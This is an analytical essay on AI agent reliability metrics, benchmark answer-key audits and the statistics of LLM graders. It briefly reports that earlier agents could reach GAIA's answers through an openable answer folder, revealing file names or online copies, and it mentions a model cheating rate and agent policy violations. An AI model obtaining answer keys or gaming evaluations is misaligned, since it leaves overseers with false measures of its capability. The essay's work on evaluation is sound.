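| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy with simulated tool failures divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1 |
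| Robustness | Environment | The same ratio with reformatted data and renamed tool settings |
| Robustness | Instructions | The same ratio with reworded instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 minus the expected calibration error |
| Predictability | Discrimination | AUROC |
| Predictability | Brier | 1 minus the Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation |
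| Safety | Harm severity | 1 minus the average severity of the tasks with violations |

The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability, using only the Brier metric for predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide rare but catastrophic failures.

The experiments covered 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. Each agent attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work such as web research and file processing, and the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after an audit. It ran each task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it. In *New Paper*, a blog post about an earlier version of the study with 14 models, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain that they chose the metrics before running the experiments so that the results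 could not influence the choice.

The main finding is that reliability has improved much more slowly than accuracy. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Agents used similar types of action from run to run but in a different order, and their costs varied widely, especially on GAIA. Most agents coped well with simulated tool failures and reformatted data, but their sensitivity to reworded instructions varied considerably. Recent models were better calibrated, but their ability to tell which tasks they had failed improved on τ-bench and not on GAIA. The newest models broke fewer rules, and their most common violations were incorrect charges and refunds.

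In November 2026, Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* still listed the same 15 agents. The latest used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The researchers had not yet tested Claude Opus 4.8, so the findings may not hold for current models.

The tracker also describes three ways earlier agents could have obtained GAIA's answers. The answer key was in a folder they could open, file names identified the benchmark, and some agents found copies of the answers online. The researchers have since removed the answers from the folder and the benchmark's name from the file names, and blocked common sites that host the answers.

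### Outcome consistency with five runs

The outcome metric is 1 for a task if all its runs agree and 0 if they are evenly split. With only a few runs, however, it is too high on average. Suppose an agent has a true probability p of succeeding on a task and makes K runs. The observed share of successes, q, averages p but varies by chance, with variance p(1 − p)/K. The average of a squared quantity is the square of its average plus its variance, so:

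average score = (2p − 1)² + 4p(1 − p)/K

An agent that succeeds at random with probability p = 0.5 should score 0, but its average score over K runs is 1/K, or 0.2 with five runs. Five runs can produce 32 equally likely sequences of successes and failures. Two are unanimous and score 1, ten are split four to one and score 0.36, and 20 are split three to two and score 0.04, for an average of 0.2.

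An evaluator can remove the bias from a benchmark average C by calculating (K × C − 1)/(K − 1). For the 15 agents on the tracker, the outcome scores range from 0.55 to 0.87, and the corrected scores range from 0.44 to 0.84. The correction does not change their order, because every agent made five runs. The correction matters when comparing studies with different numbers of runs, since without it the random agent would score 0.5 with two runs and 0.05 with 20. Adding 1 to the corrected score and dividing by 2 gives the probability that two runs of the same task agree, which is 72% for the lowest-scoring agent and 92% for the highest.

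The sampling error is also considerable. Suppose an agent's five runs all agree on 18 of the 26 τ-bench tasks, split four to one on four tasks, and split three to two on the other four. The consistency score is 0.75, but its standard error as an estimate for a wider population of tasks is 0.07. A difference of 0.1 between two agents on τ-bench is therefore weak evidence that one is more consistent.

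### The correction and what it left out

The original formula had a worse problem, because it gave every task with mixed results a score of 0. The formula was 1 minus the ratio of the sample variance to q(1 − q), and the sample variance is q(1 − q) × K/(K − 1). For any task with mixed results, q(1 − q) cancels and the ratio is always K/(K − 1), or 1.25 with five runs. This gives −0.25, which was then set to 0. An agent that succeeded in four of five runs got the same score as one that succeeded in two, so the metric was only the share of tasks on which all runs agreed.

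The researchers corrected the mistake in the final version of the paper after four readers reported it. Princeton attributes it to the use of the sample variance, which is slightly larger than the variance of the observed runs. Using the variance of the observed runs instead would not have been enough, because its ratio to q(1 − q) is exactly 1 and every mixed task would still score 0. The corrected formula therefore also replaces q(1 − q) with 0.25, the largest possible variance of a pass-or-fail result.

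That second change affects the claim that the metric does not depend on accuracy. An appendix to the paper still describes outcome consistency as normalized by the largest variance possible at the agent's accuracy level, which would separate it from capability, but the corrected formula divides by 0.25 for every agent. An agent with overall accuracy a therefore has a true outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0 at 50% accuracy, 0.36 at 80% and 0.81 at 95%, so an agent whose accuracy rises from 80% to 95% has a higher minimum score even if its successes remain completely unpredictable.

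The minimum is also high for agents that nearly always fail. On the tracker, the agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7%, has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models are often at least as consistent as larger ones, and suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Consistent failure could also explain part of this pattern in outcome consistency, as the researchers suggest for GAIA's harder tasks.

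Dividing the average within-task variance by a(1 − a) would remove this dependence. Subtracting that ratio from 1 gives the two refund agents with 90% accuracy different scores: 1 for the agent that always fails on the same tasks, and 0 for the one with a 90% chance of success on every task. Princeton's formula gives them 1 and 0.64, or 1 and 0.71 with the bias from five runs. The ratio is undefined for an agent that never fails and would be imprecise for one that rarely fails.

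### Robustness ratios

The cap on the robustness ratios lowers the scores of perfectly robust agents. Even if rewording the instructions makes no difference to an agent, its accuracy with the new wording will be a little above or below its normal accuracy by chance. The ratio falls below 1 when the new accuracy is lower, but the cap stops it from rising above 1 when the new accuracy is higher, so the errors no longer cancel out.

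The size of this penalty depends on the number of runs and on accuracy. The table shows the average score of a perfectly robust agent on 26 tasks, assuming it has the same chance of success on every task.

| Accuracy | Runs per task in each condition | Average robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 0.95 |
| 80% | 5 | 0.98 |
| 20% | 5 | 0.91 |

The less accurate agent loses more because the same chance variation is larger in proportion to its accuracy. A lucky result in the normal condition also lowers all three robustness ratios, since they share a denominator. An evaluator could avoid the penalty by reporting the uncapped ratio with a confidence interval, or the paired difference between the two conditions. Chance probably doesn't explain the lowest scores for reworded instructions, which go down to 0.76 on the tracker, but it could easily explain differences of a few hundredths.

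More basically, the high scores for coping with faults are weak evidence that agents recover from tool failures, because the test program handles most of the faults itself. According to the paper's pseudocode, it selects 20% of tool calls for a fault, then retries each one up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. All three retries fail only 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the time. The agent therefore receives a failure on about 2% of its tool calls and notices at most a short delay on the other selected calls, so nearly any agent would score well.

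### Harm severity

The severity metric covers only the tasks on which the agent broke a rule. It weights the worst violation in each task at 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. This separates how serious violations are from how often they occur, but it makes the scores least reliable for the agents that break rules least often. If an agent complies in 98% of 130 τ-bench runs, its score depends on two or three violations. The four agents with the best compliance on the tracker, between 97% and 99%, have some of the highest and lowest severity scores, from 0.44 to 0.88.

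The metric can also fall when an agent becomes safer. Suppose an agent commits nine minor violations and one serious one. The average severity is 0.325, so the metric is 0.675. If the developer eliminates the nine minor violations, the average severity rises to 1 and the metric drops to 0. Princeton sets the metric to 1 when there are no violations. The combined safety score avoids this problem because it multiplies severity by frequency. Over 130 runs, it would rise from 0.975 to 0.992 once the minor violations were eliminated.

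OpenAI's GPT-4o finds the violations and rates errors from 0 to 10. Its instructions label ratings of 6 to 8 as high severity, with the exposure of personal data as an example. But the formula counts ratings above 5.5 and up to 8 as medium, and those from 1.5 to 5.5 as low. A data leak rated 7 therefore counts half as much as its label suggests. The finding that most violations are of low or moderate severity depends partly on this conversion. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that using a language model as judge raises its own reliability concerns, and they name human-validated safety metrics as future work.

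### Accuracy and the equal weights

The overall reliability score has a correlation of 0.92 with accuracy across the 15 agents on the tracker, although Rabanser and colleagues describe their metrics as independent of raw accuracy. The correlation is 0.93 for predictability, 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness. These correlations alone do not show that the metrics measure accuracy, because better models might also be more reliable. But the formulas would create some of the correlation even if they were not, because the Brier metric can rise with accuracy while an agent's confidence remains uninformative.

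Predictability largely determines the ranking, even though the three dimensions have equal weights, because it varies about three times as much between agents as consistency or robustness. The highest-ranked agent has an overall score of 0.87 and the lowest 0.69, and about 0.14 of that 0.18 gap comes from predictability. The second-ranked agent is more consistent and more robust than the first, but ranks below it because its Brier metric is lower.

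A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, objected that the right weights depend on the application and that combining correlated metrics may count the same property twice. Rabanser and colleagues accept that other weights may suit other uses, and advise users to look at the individual metrics. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses most of the same measures without combining them, and sets a minimum acceptable result before testing begins. This seems better for a buyer, because good calibration cannot make up for giving different customers different answers.

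How far reliability appears to lag behind accuracy also depends on the scale of the overall reliability score. The lowest-ranked agent already scored 0.92 for robustness, which left that part of the score little room to improve. Accuracy rises from 16.7% for the lowest-ranked agent to 74.6% for the highest, which looks much larger than the rise in reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. However, the failure rate falls by 70% and the shortfall from perfect reliability falls by 58%. Reliability still improves less, but the difference is much smaller than the raw scores suggest. The authors concede in their blog post that reliability can improve more slowly than accuracy without being slow in absolute terms. Extending their trend in a straight line would give full reliability in three years, although they consider such a projection unrealistic.

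### Two objections to the idea

Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability does not yet make reliability redundant, because current agents are far from 100% accuracy. They agree that an agent with 100% accuracy would be perfectly consistent. Until agents reach that point, accuracy alone cannot distinguish agents like the two refund agents. In the blog post, they estimate that reliability would stop being a separate concern for high-stakes autonomous work only at an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%.

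The difference between the two refund agents is a good reason to measure more than accuracy, but it does not show that Princeton's particular scores add much information. A better test would be whether the scores predict which of two equally accurate agents causes fewer problems in use. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) applies four of the metrics to five agents on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research. This is closer to a comparison of equally accurate agents, because accuracy on CORE-Bench no longer distinguishes the agents well.

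The other objection is that consistency is not always desirable. A brainstorming assistant that gives the same ideas every time would score well but be of little use. An agent that can take several routes to a solution may also cope better with obstacles. Rabanser and colleagues reply that users can leave out or reweight any dimension that conflicts with their purpose. That is reasonable for an individual company, but it means that a single public ranking cannot show which agent is most reliable for every use.

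The researchers also acknowledge that they used only two benchmarks, with one scaffold for each, and that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be at the settings that maximize accuracy. Using only one scaffold may be the more serious limitation, because in Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, changing the scaffold moved Devstral-2's score by almost 29 points, far more than any variation between runs.

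## Audits: wrong answer keys and broken tests

Running an agent many times averages out random error, but a task with a wrong answer key gives the same wrong mark on every run. Suppose 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, so that correct answers to those tasks count as failures. If e is the agent's true failure rate and its own mistakes never happen to match a wrong key, the failure rate it shows on the benchmark will average

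0.05 + 0.95 × e

An agent that fails 1% of the time will have a measured failure rate of about 6.0%, and one that fails 0.2% of the time will have a measured rate of about 5.2%. The second agent fails a fifth as often, but a buyer who sees success rates of 94.0% and 94.8% would probably consider them about equal. The same key distorts the comparison much less when agents are unreliable. In each row of the table, one agent's true failure rate is five times the other's.

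| True failure rates | Failure rates shown | Ratio shown |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 10% | 52.5% and 14.5% | 3.6 |
| 10% and 2% | 14.5% and 6.9% | 2.1 |
| 1% and 0.2% | 6.0% and 5.2% | 1.1 |

For the agent with a true failure rate of 1%, about five in every six recorded failures are false.

The absolute difference between the two best agents barely changes, from 0.80 to 0.76 points. If both attempt the same tasks and the evaluator compares them task by task, the tasks with wrong keys cancel out because both agents fail them. If the agents attempt separate samples of tasks, the evaluator would need about 1,460 tasks per agent with a perfect key, or about 14,300 with the flawed one, to detect the difference with 80% power.

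Subtracting the 5% afterwards rarely works, because the evaluator would have to know the share of wrong keys very precisely. An audit of 200 random tasks would estimate it with a standard error of 1.5 points, which is larger than either agent's failure rate. To measure very reliable agents, evaluators have to find and fix the bad tasks.

### Benchmarks that models seemed to have mastered

Developers often retire a benchmark once models score around 95%, assuming that errors in the benchmark cause most of the remaining failures. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked this assumption for fifteen older benchmarks, sampling randomly from many of the large ones. They gave each question to several leading models of January 2025 and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong answer keys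 and removed badly written questions. The table shows some of their counts.

| Benchmark | Questions checked | Removed | Key corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 300 | 26 | 1 |
| SVAMP (school mathematics) | 300 | 27 | 3 |
| MMLU high-school mathematics | 270 | 2 | 0 |
| TabFact (statements about tables) | 200 | 27 | 3 |
| HotpotQA (reading) | 250 | 86 | 4 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 0 |

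The paper's text gives GSM8K's error rate as 5%, but the rate calculated from these counts is 9%. In GSM8K, SVAMP and TabFact, the share of bad questions was larger than the failure rate developers reported for their best models.

For most of the fifteen benchmarks, label noise caused more than half of the models' failures. The remaining failures were real mistakes, and on most of the cleaned benchmarks no model answered every question correctly. Several models, when asked which of two events came second, named the first event more than 85% of the time. The usual assumption that the remaining errors on retired benchmarks are label noise was therefore only partly correct, and it had hidden simple mistakes that the models made regularly. The models tested are now out of date, but the original benchmarks still contain the bad questions.

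### Errors that experts missed

FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, was built far more carefully. Mathematicians wrote the problems and other experts reviewed them. When Epoch AI had a random subsample reviewed a second time, about one problem in 20 needed correction. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. According to the final count in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the new version addressed errors in 42% of the 350 problems, correcting 135 and removing 12.

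The early estimate came from a random sample, so a biased choice of problems cannot explain why it was so low. If both reviews applied the same standard, the second reviewers caught only about one error in eight. A low error rate from an audit may therefore mean only that the auditors did not check carefully enough.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all models scored higher on the corrected version, while the rankings stayed similar. It does not compare any model's scores on the two versions, but the rise could have been large, because a perfect model would have scored only 58% on the old version if every error made correct answers fail. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the main part of the corrected version.

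The errors may also have distorted conclusions about what models could do. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* counted 57% of the problems as solved. It allowed for errors in 10% and concluded that about 20% were probably out of reach for the models of the time. Some of those problems may have been unsolved only because their answer keys were wrong. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, one public problem had an error in the question itself, and several models had correctly solved it as written.

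Correcting a benchmark's answer key can change how agents rank. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected 100 items from BIRD, a benchmark in which agents translate questions into database queries, and ran all 16 open-source agents from the BIRD leaderboard on the original and corrected versions. It concluded that the errors undermine the leaderboard. Wrong keys preserve the order of agents only if they affect all agents about equally. An agent whose developer tuned it to the benchmark's mistakes will lose that advantage once they are corrected.

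Comparisons with model answers have also led experts to find errors in their own answer keys. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research calculations from theoretical physicists. They first marked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrong on several problems it had solved correctly. When consulted, the contributors found subtle errors in their own solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with the model's. The model's final score was 49 out of 50. The researchers do not say how many keys changed, but each problem is worth two percentage points, so three uncorrected keys would have raised the model's failure rate from 2% to 8%.

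The remaining failure is also doubtful evidence against the model. No model solved the task, which was to find a differential equation that produces a given curve, but Chandra and colleagues describe the information in the task as slightly imprecise. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts regrade answers on existing physics benchmarks. They likewise reported broken evaluations and models close to the maximum score.

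### Tests that reject good code and accept bad code

Coding benchmarks use hidden tests instead of a written answer key, and these tests can reject correct solutions or accept wrong ones. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to remove faulty tasks from an earlier benchmark. Three experts reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a further audit of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 82 tasks (59.4%).

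In 49 of them, the tests enforced details that the task description did not require. For example, one set of tests imported a new function by a name that the description never mentioned, so a working fix without that function would fail. In another 26, the tests checked for features that were not in the description, and the remaining seven had other problems.

OpenAI did not rescore any models, but the counts allow a rough estimate of the effect. The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so broken tasks would account for most of the remaining 19.1 points.

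Yet OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that the hidden tests required, along with the software version that introduced it. The model probably learned this from the software's release notes during training. Success on a broken task can therefore be a sign that a model has seen the answer.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each flagged task and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 as broken. Engineers, five per task, also reviewed the 286 tasks and marked 249 as broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

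This audit also covered tests too weak to catch incomplete fixes. This was the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks according to the engineers, and in 4.1% according to the agent-assisted review. Because weak tests raise scores and overly strict ones lower them, a buyer cannot tell from the share of broken tasks alone whether a published score is too high or too low. Models had already reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro, which would have been impossible if all the broken tasks rejected every solution.

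### Which reliability metrics change

In customer service benchmarks, a wrong answer key can reward an agent for breaking the rules. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) audits τ-bench and gives an airline task as an example. The policy allows an agent to compensate a customer for a delayed flight only after changing or cancelling the booking. This customer wanted to do neither, but the key required the agent to issue a $150 certificate, so an agent could pass only by breaking the policy.

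Rabanser and colleagues report that this audit found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so they used only the other 26. Princeton's *Benchmark* page lists further faults, such as wrong passenger details in the answer key and requests for dates that had already passed. Rabanser and colleagues also compared their metrics on all 50 tasks and on the 26. On the 26, accuracy was significantly higher for all agents, and predictability and safety were better for almost all, but consistency and robustness did not reliably improve.

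Much of this pattern follows from the formulas. Suppose an agent states 95% confidence on every task and actually succeeds on 95% of them. If a tenth of the answer keys are wrong, its recorded success rate will be 85.5%, and it will look overconfident by 9.5 points. Rabanser and colleagues give the same explanation for why calibration improved most.

Wrong answer keys do not change the robustness ratio. If an agent's accuracy is 80% with the original instructions and 72% with reworded ones, the ratio is 72/80, or 0.9. If a tenth of the tasks have wrong keys, the accuracies fall to 72% and 64.8%, but the ratio is still 0.9.

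Outcome consistency can fall when an evaluator removes bad tasks, because an agent fails every time on a task whose answer key it can never match, and this counts as perfect consistency. Suppose a tenth of the tasks are like this and the agent has an 80% chance of success on every other task. Its consistency score would be 0.42, and removing the bad tasks would lower it to the true value of 0.36. Ambiguous tasks lower the score instead, because an agent may read them differently on each run. Removing both kinds of task could therefore move the score either way.

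The improvement in safety is harder to explain, because a language model finds the rule violations by reading the conversations. Perhaps the contradictory tasks led agents to break more rules. The comparison also changes the set of tasks, so some of the differences may come from the 26 tasks being easier. Running the agents on all 50 tasks before and after correction would avoid this problem, and Cuadron and colleagues have released a corrected version that keeps the original range of tasks. Dropping 24 tasks also increases the standard error for generalized accuracy by about 40%. The most accurate agent on Princeton's page scores 83.1% on the 26 tasks, so real failures remain.

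### How auditors find bad tasks

Expert review of every task is the most direct method, but it is expensive, and experts can miss most of the errors, as they did with FrontierMath. Many auditors therefore use models to decide which tasks experts should check. Vendrow and colleagues used the simplest signal, which is disagreement between a model's answer and the key. They describe their counts as a lower bound because this method misses any task where all the models agree with a wrong key.

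Item response theory, which NIST's difficulty models resemble, gives more weight to the judgment of stronger models. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied it to 114 models and seven benchmarks. Their model for the probability that a system's answer matches the key is

p = c + (d − c) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is how sharply the probability changes with ability. The floor c is the chance of a match for very weak systems, and the ceiling d is the chance for very strong ones.

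Land and Bikel first estimated the systems' abilities from items on which better systems did better. They then fitted each item twice, once with the ceiling fixed at 1 and once at 0. A ceiling of 0 means that stronger systems are less likely than weaker ones to match the key. They flagged the 874 items that fitted better with a ceiling of 0. Of these, 81% were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding subjective ones, 95% had wrong keys.

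With about 18,300 unflagged items, the 3% corresponds to roughly 550 bad ones. The flagged group contained about 700, so the method missed around two bad items in every five. It is a good way to decide what to check first, but passing it does not show that a benchmark is free of bad items. A much simpler method, ranking items by how many of the ten strongest systems disagreed with the answer key, did almost as well, with 91.5% precision in its top 200.

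The same analysis can also flag models that may have learned a benchmark's errors. One model trained to score other models' answers agreed with 78% of the wrong keys, compared with 38% for similar models. Land and Bikel suggest that its training data may have overlapped with the benchmarks, or that its developers had tuned it to them too closely. They also traced some wrong keys to errors that later benchmarks had copied from older ones such as GSM8K. If one benchmark took its questions from another, agreement between their keys is therefore weak evidence that the keys are right.

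### When the tested models choose the tasks

An audit that checks only one agent's failures can raise that agent's score relative to others. Suppose two equally good agents attempt 1,000 tasks, of which 100 are ambiguous, with two reasonable answers. The answer key lists only one of them, and each agent gives that answer half the time. On the other 900 tasks, both succeed 95% of the time, so both score 90.5%. An auditor checks only the first agent's failures and removes the 50 ambiguous tasks among them. The first agent succeeded on all 50 remaining ambiguous tasks, but the second succeeded on only about 25. Their scores become 95.3% and about 92.6%, even though the agents are equally good.

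Checking the failures of both agents would remove this advantage. It would still miss false successes, in which a wrong answer matches a wrong key or passes a weak test. An audit of failures alone can therefore raise a model's score but has little chance of lowering it. The SWE-bench Verified audit has this limitation, and *TheoPhysEval* may too, since its reported corrections to the solutions all came from problems that GPT-6 Astra seemed to have failed. The physicists did confirm those corrections, which makes them much more credible than a model's disagreement alone.

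*MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) corrects a benchmark of questions about long documents. Its corrections come from questions that one system answered confidently but got no credit for. The researchers acknowledge that this sample is biased and that the error rate of the whole benchmark remains unknown. In about 95 cases, a capable system disagreed with the answer key but the researchers could not prove the key wrong, so they recorded the disagreement and left the key unchanged. This seems the right default, because changing the key without proof would replace it with the system's opinion.

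Land and Bikel's results are also partly circular. They measured their method against labels that GPT-5.4 produced by combining several strong models' judgments. If strong models share a misconception, they will all reject a correct answer key, and GPT-5.4 may well agree with them. The 81% and 95% figures therefore partly measure agreement among models. A blind expert review of a random sample would be a better test.

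OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro reduced one form of this bias by having the engineers reach their own judgment before they saw the automated analysis. An evaluator can go further by also checking a random sample of tasks that the models passed and publishing scores on both the original and corrected benchmark.

### Wrong keys and ambiguous tasks

Vendrow and colleagues' audit found fewer wrong answer keys than flawed questions. They corrected 26 keys and removed 310 questions, not counting a visual benchmark that they relabeled completely. Some of the removed questions contradicted themselves, and others had several reasonable answers. One reading test included the question "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?", which someone had created by changing "is" to "isn't" so that the passage would not answer it.

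An auditor can correct a wrong answer key without changing the task. An ambiguous task has no single correct key, so the auditor has to delete the task, rewrite it or accept more than one answer. Chandra and colleagues accepted more than one answer for two physics problems that left some conventions open. Their key allows the conventions that the tested agents used, so a later agent that uses another reasonable convention could still be marked wrong.

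A fair test can include some ambiguity. OpenAI's investigators separated tasks that a programmer could clarify by reading the surrounding code from tasks that omitted something nobody could infer. Cuadron and colleagues treat the instruction to "pay with the credit card" as a flaw in τ-bench when the customer has several cards on file. It is a flaw if the answer key accepts only one card and the simulated customer cannot say which. But real customers also send vague requests, and a good refund agent would ask which card they mean. A company that expects many such requests should keep ambiguous tasks in its own test and grade the agent on whether it asks before moving any money.

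## Tests of graders: human raters and language models

Many outputs can't be checked against an answer key, so a grader has to judge, for example, whether a refund agent explained itself clearly or broke a rule. Different graders can score the same material very differently. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to classify English questions as safe, dual-use or unsafe. The questions sought advice or decisions in areas such as finance. Google's Gemma 3 27B classified 13% of the questions as safe, while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B classified 81% as safe.

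### Agreement statistics

Evaluators usually check a grader by comparing its marks with someone else's. Raw agreement is the share of outputs that get the same mark from both. It is nearly always high when failures are rare, because two raters who pass almost everything will mostly agree. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two raters would agree if each kept the same share of passes and failures but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In each row of the table, two raters mark 1,000 outputs and disagree on 20.

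| Share each rater fails | Outputs both fail | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 490 | 98% | 0.96 |
| 2% | 10 | 98% | 0.49 |
| 1% | 0 | 98% | −0.01 |

In the last row the raters never fail the same output, yet 98% of their marks match.

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Unlike kappa, it allows for missing marks and any number of raters, as *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) explains, and on a rating scale it can treat near misses as smaller disagreements. Like kappa, it can be low despite high agreement when some outcomes are rare. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters were unanimous on 93% of student responses for one criterion, but alpha was only 0.15. In *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), everyone agreed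 that none of the agent's replies was antisocial, which left alpha undefined.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object that kappa and alpha can fall towards zero even when a grader handles the rare class well. A grader that marks 95% of violations and 95% of clean outputs correctly has a kappa of 0.90 against the truth when half the outputs are violations, but 0.26 when 1% are. The drop is informative, because only 16% of the grader's flags are correct when violations are that rare. But because kappa depends on how common violations are, kappas from tests with different violation rates are not comparable.

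### Rater error and legitimate disagreement

Two people may mark an output differently because one made a mistake or because they interpret the criterion differently. They may also differ because both find either mark reasonable but the form allows only one, as *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) points out. If 70% of such people choose "helpful" and a language model always chooses "unhelpful", the model will disagree with most of them even though they all consider its mark reasonable.

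Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters tick every answer they find reasonable, or adding a "maybe" option. They tested five commercial models as graders of toxic text. The usual validation method selected a grader that performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for ambiguity.

Asking raters to mark some outputs again later helps to separate mistakes from disagreements about the criterion. A rater who reverses a mark may have made a mistake the first time, while two raters who keep their opposite marks probably disagree about the criterion. A majority vote reduces the effect of mistakes, but when the criterion is disputed, it only shows which view was more common among the raters.

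### Recent agreement figures

Agreement between graders depends heavily on the kind of judgment. *MKA* (2026) used pass-or-fail criteria for professional tasks, and *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) had graders decide whether a reply violated a given rule. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), experts compared pieces of work from their own occupation. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) counted how often two percentage scores were within ten points of each other. The table follows this order.

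| Judgment | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and the automated grader |
|---|---|---|
| Professional criteria, pass or fail | 99.8% | 96.2% (kappa 0.91) |
| Rule violation, yes or no | 88.9% (kappa 0.76) | 86.7% (kappa 0.71) |
| Which piece of work is better | 71% | 66% |
| Scores within ten points | 46.7% | 40% |

The small gaps between the columns can be misleading. In *MKA*, the grader disagreed with people 3.8% of the time, 19 times as often as people disagreed with each other (0.2%). The five-point gap in agreement in *GDPval* probably reflects a larger gap in accuracy. If every comparison had one right answer and all errors were independent, experts who agree with each other 71% of the time would each be right about 82% of the time, and the grader about 75%. The human kappa in *EUDAIMONIA* comes from only 90 comparisons, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.6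 to 0.9.

The business benchmark's grader was also 6.4 points more lenient than people on average. Such a bias can go undetected in a correlation. In *SteuerLLM* (2026), three evaluators with a background in tax law gave the same mark to only three of 20 statements. The automated grader's marks had a rank correlation of 0.72 with averaged human marks, and this figure would be the same if the grader had added a point to every answer.

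A language model's low agreement with people can also reflect an unclear task. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeated 14 studies in which people classified texts. In the seven studies where people agreed more with each other, alpha averaged 0.61 between people and, excluding one model, ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between people and models. In the other seven, it was 0.28 between people and 0.29 to 0.44 between people and the same models.

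### How a grader's errors change the score

Let success be the positive case for the moment. Sensitivity is then the share of successful runs that the grader passes, and specificity the share of failed runs that it fails. For an agent with a true success rate θ, the average result is:

marked success rate = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a grader with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. An agent that succeeds half the time gets a score of 60%, and one that succeeds 90% of the time gets 84%. The grader's false passes and false failures cancel out only when the true success rate is 75%.

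The 40-point difference between these agents has shrunk to 24 points. Collot and colleagues show that the true difference is always multiplied by Youden's J (sensitivity + specificity − 1), which is 0.6 here. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and one that marks at random has a J of 0.

For rare failures the distortion is much worse. From here on, a violation is the positive case. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 1% of its runs, and a grader flags 80% of the violations and clears 97% of the clean runs. In 10,000 runs, the average result would be:

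| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Clean runs | 297 | 9,603 | 9,900 |
| Total | 377 | 9,623 | 10,000 |

The grader flags 3.8% of runs, nearly four times the true rate of 1%, and 79% of its flags are wrong. The usual 95% interval runs from 3.4% to 4.1%, far above the true rate. About 97% of the grader's marks are correct, but a program that cleared every run would be correct 99% of the time.

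The flagged rate also falls very little when a model commits fewer violations. Halving the violations would lower it only to 3.4%, and eliminating them would leave it at 3.0%. False flags alone from a grader with 99.2% specificity could produce a cheating rate of 0.8%, the rate Gray Swan reports for GPT-6.2 Astra.

Collot and colleagues recommend choosing the grader with the highest J. On a set with 8.3% violations, they compare one grader with 76% sensitivity and 85% specificity (J = 0.61) with another at 57% and 92% (J = 0.49). The second grader has higher plain accuracy despite its lower J. But J measures only the fraction of a true difference between agents that remains after grading, and false flags also add noise. Based on Collot and colleagues' counts, the two graders would need almost the same number of runs to detect a given difference between agents.

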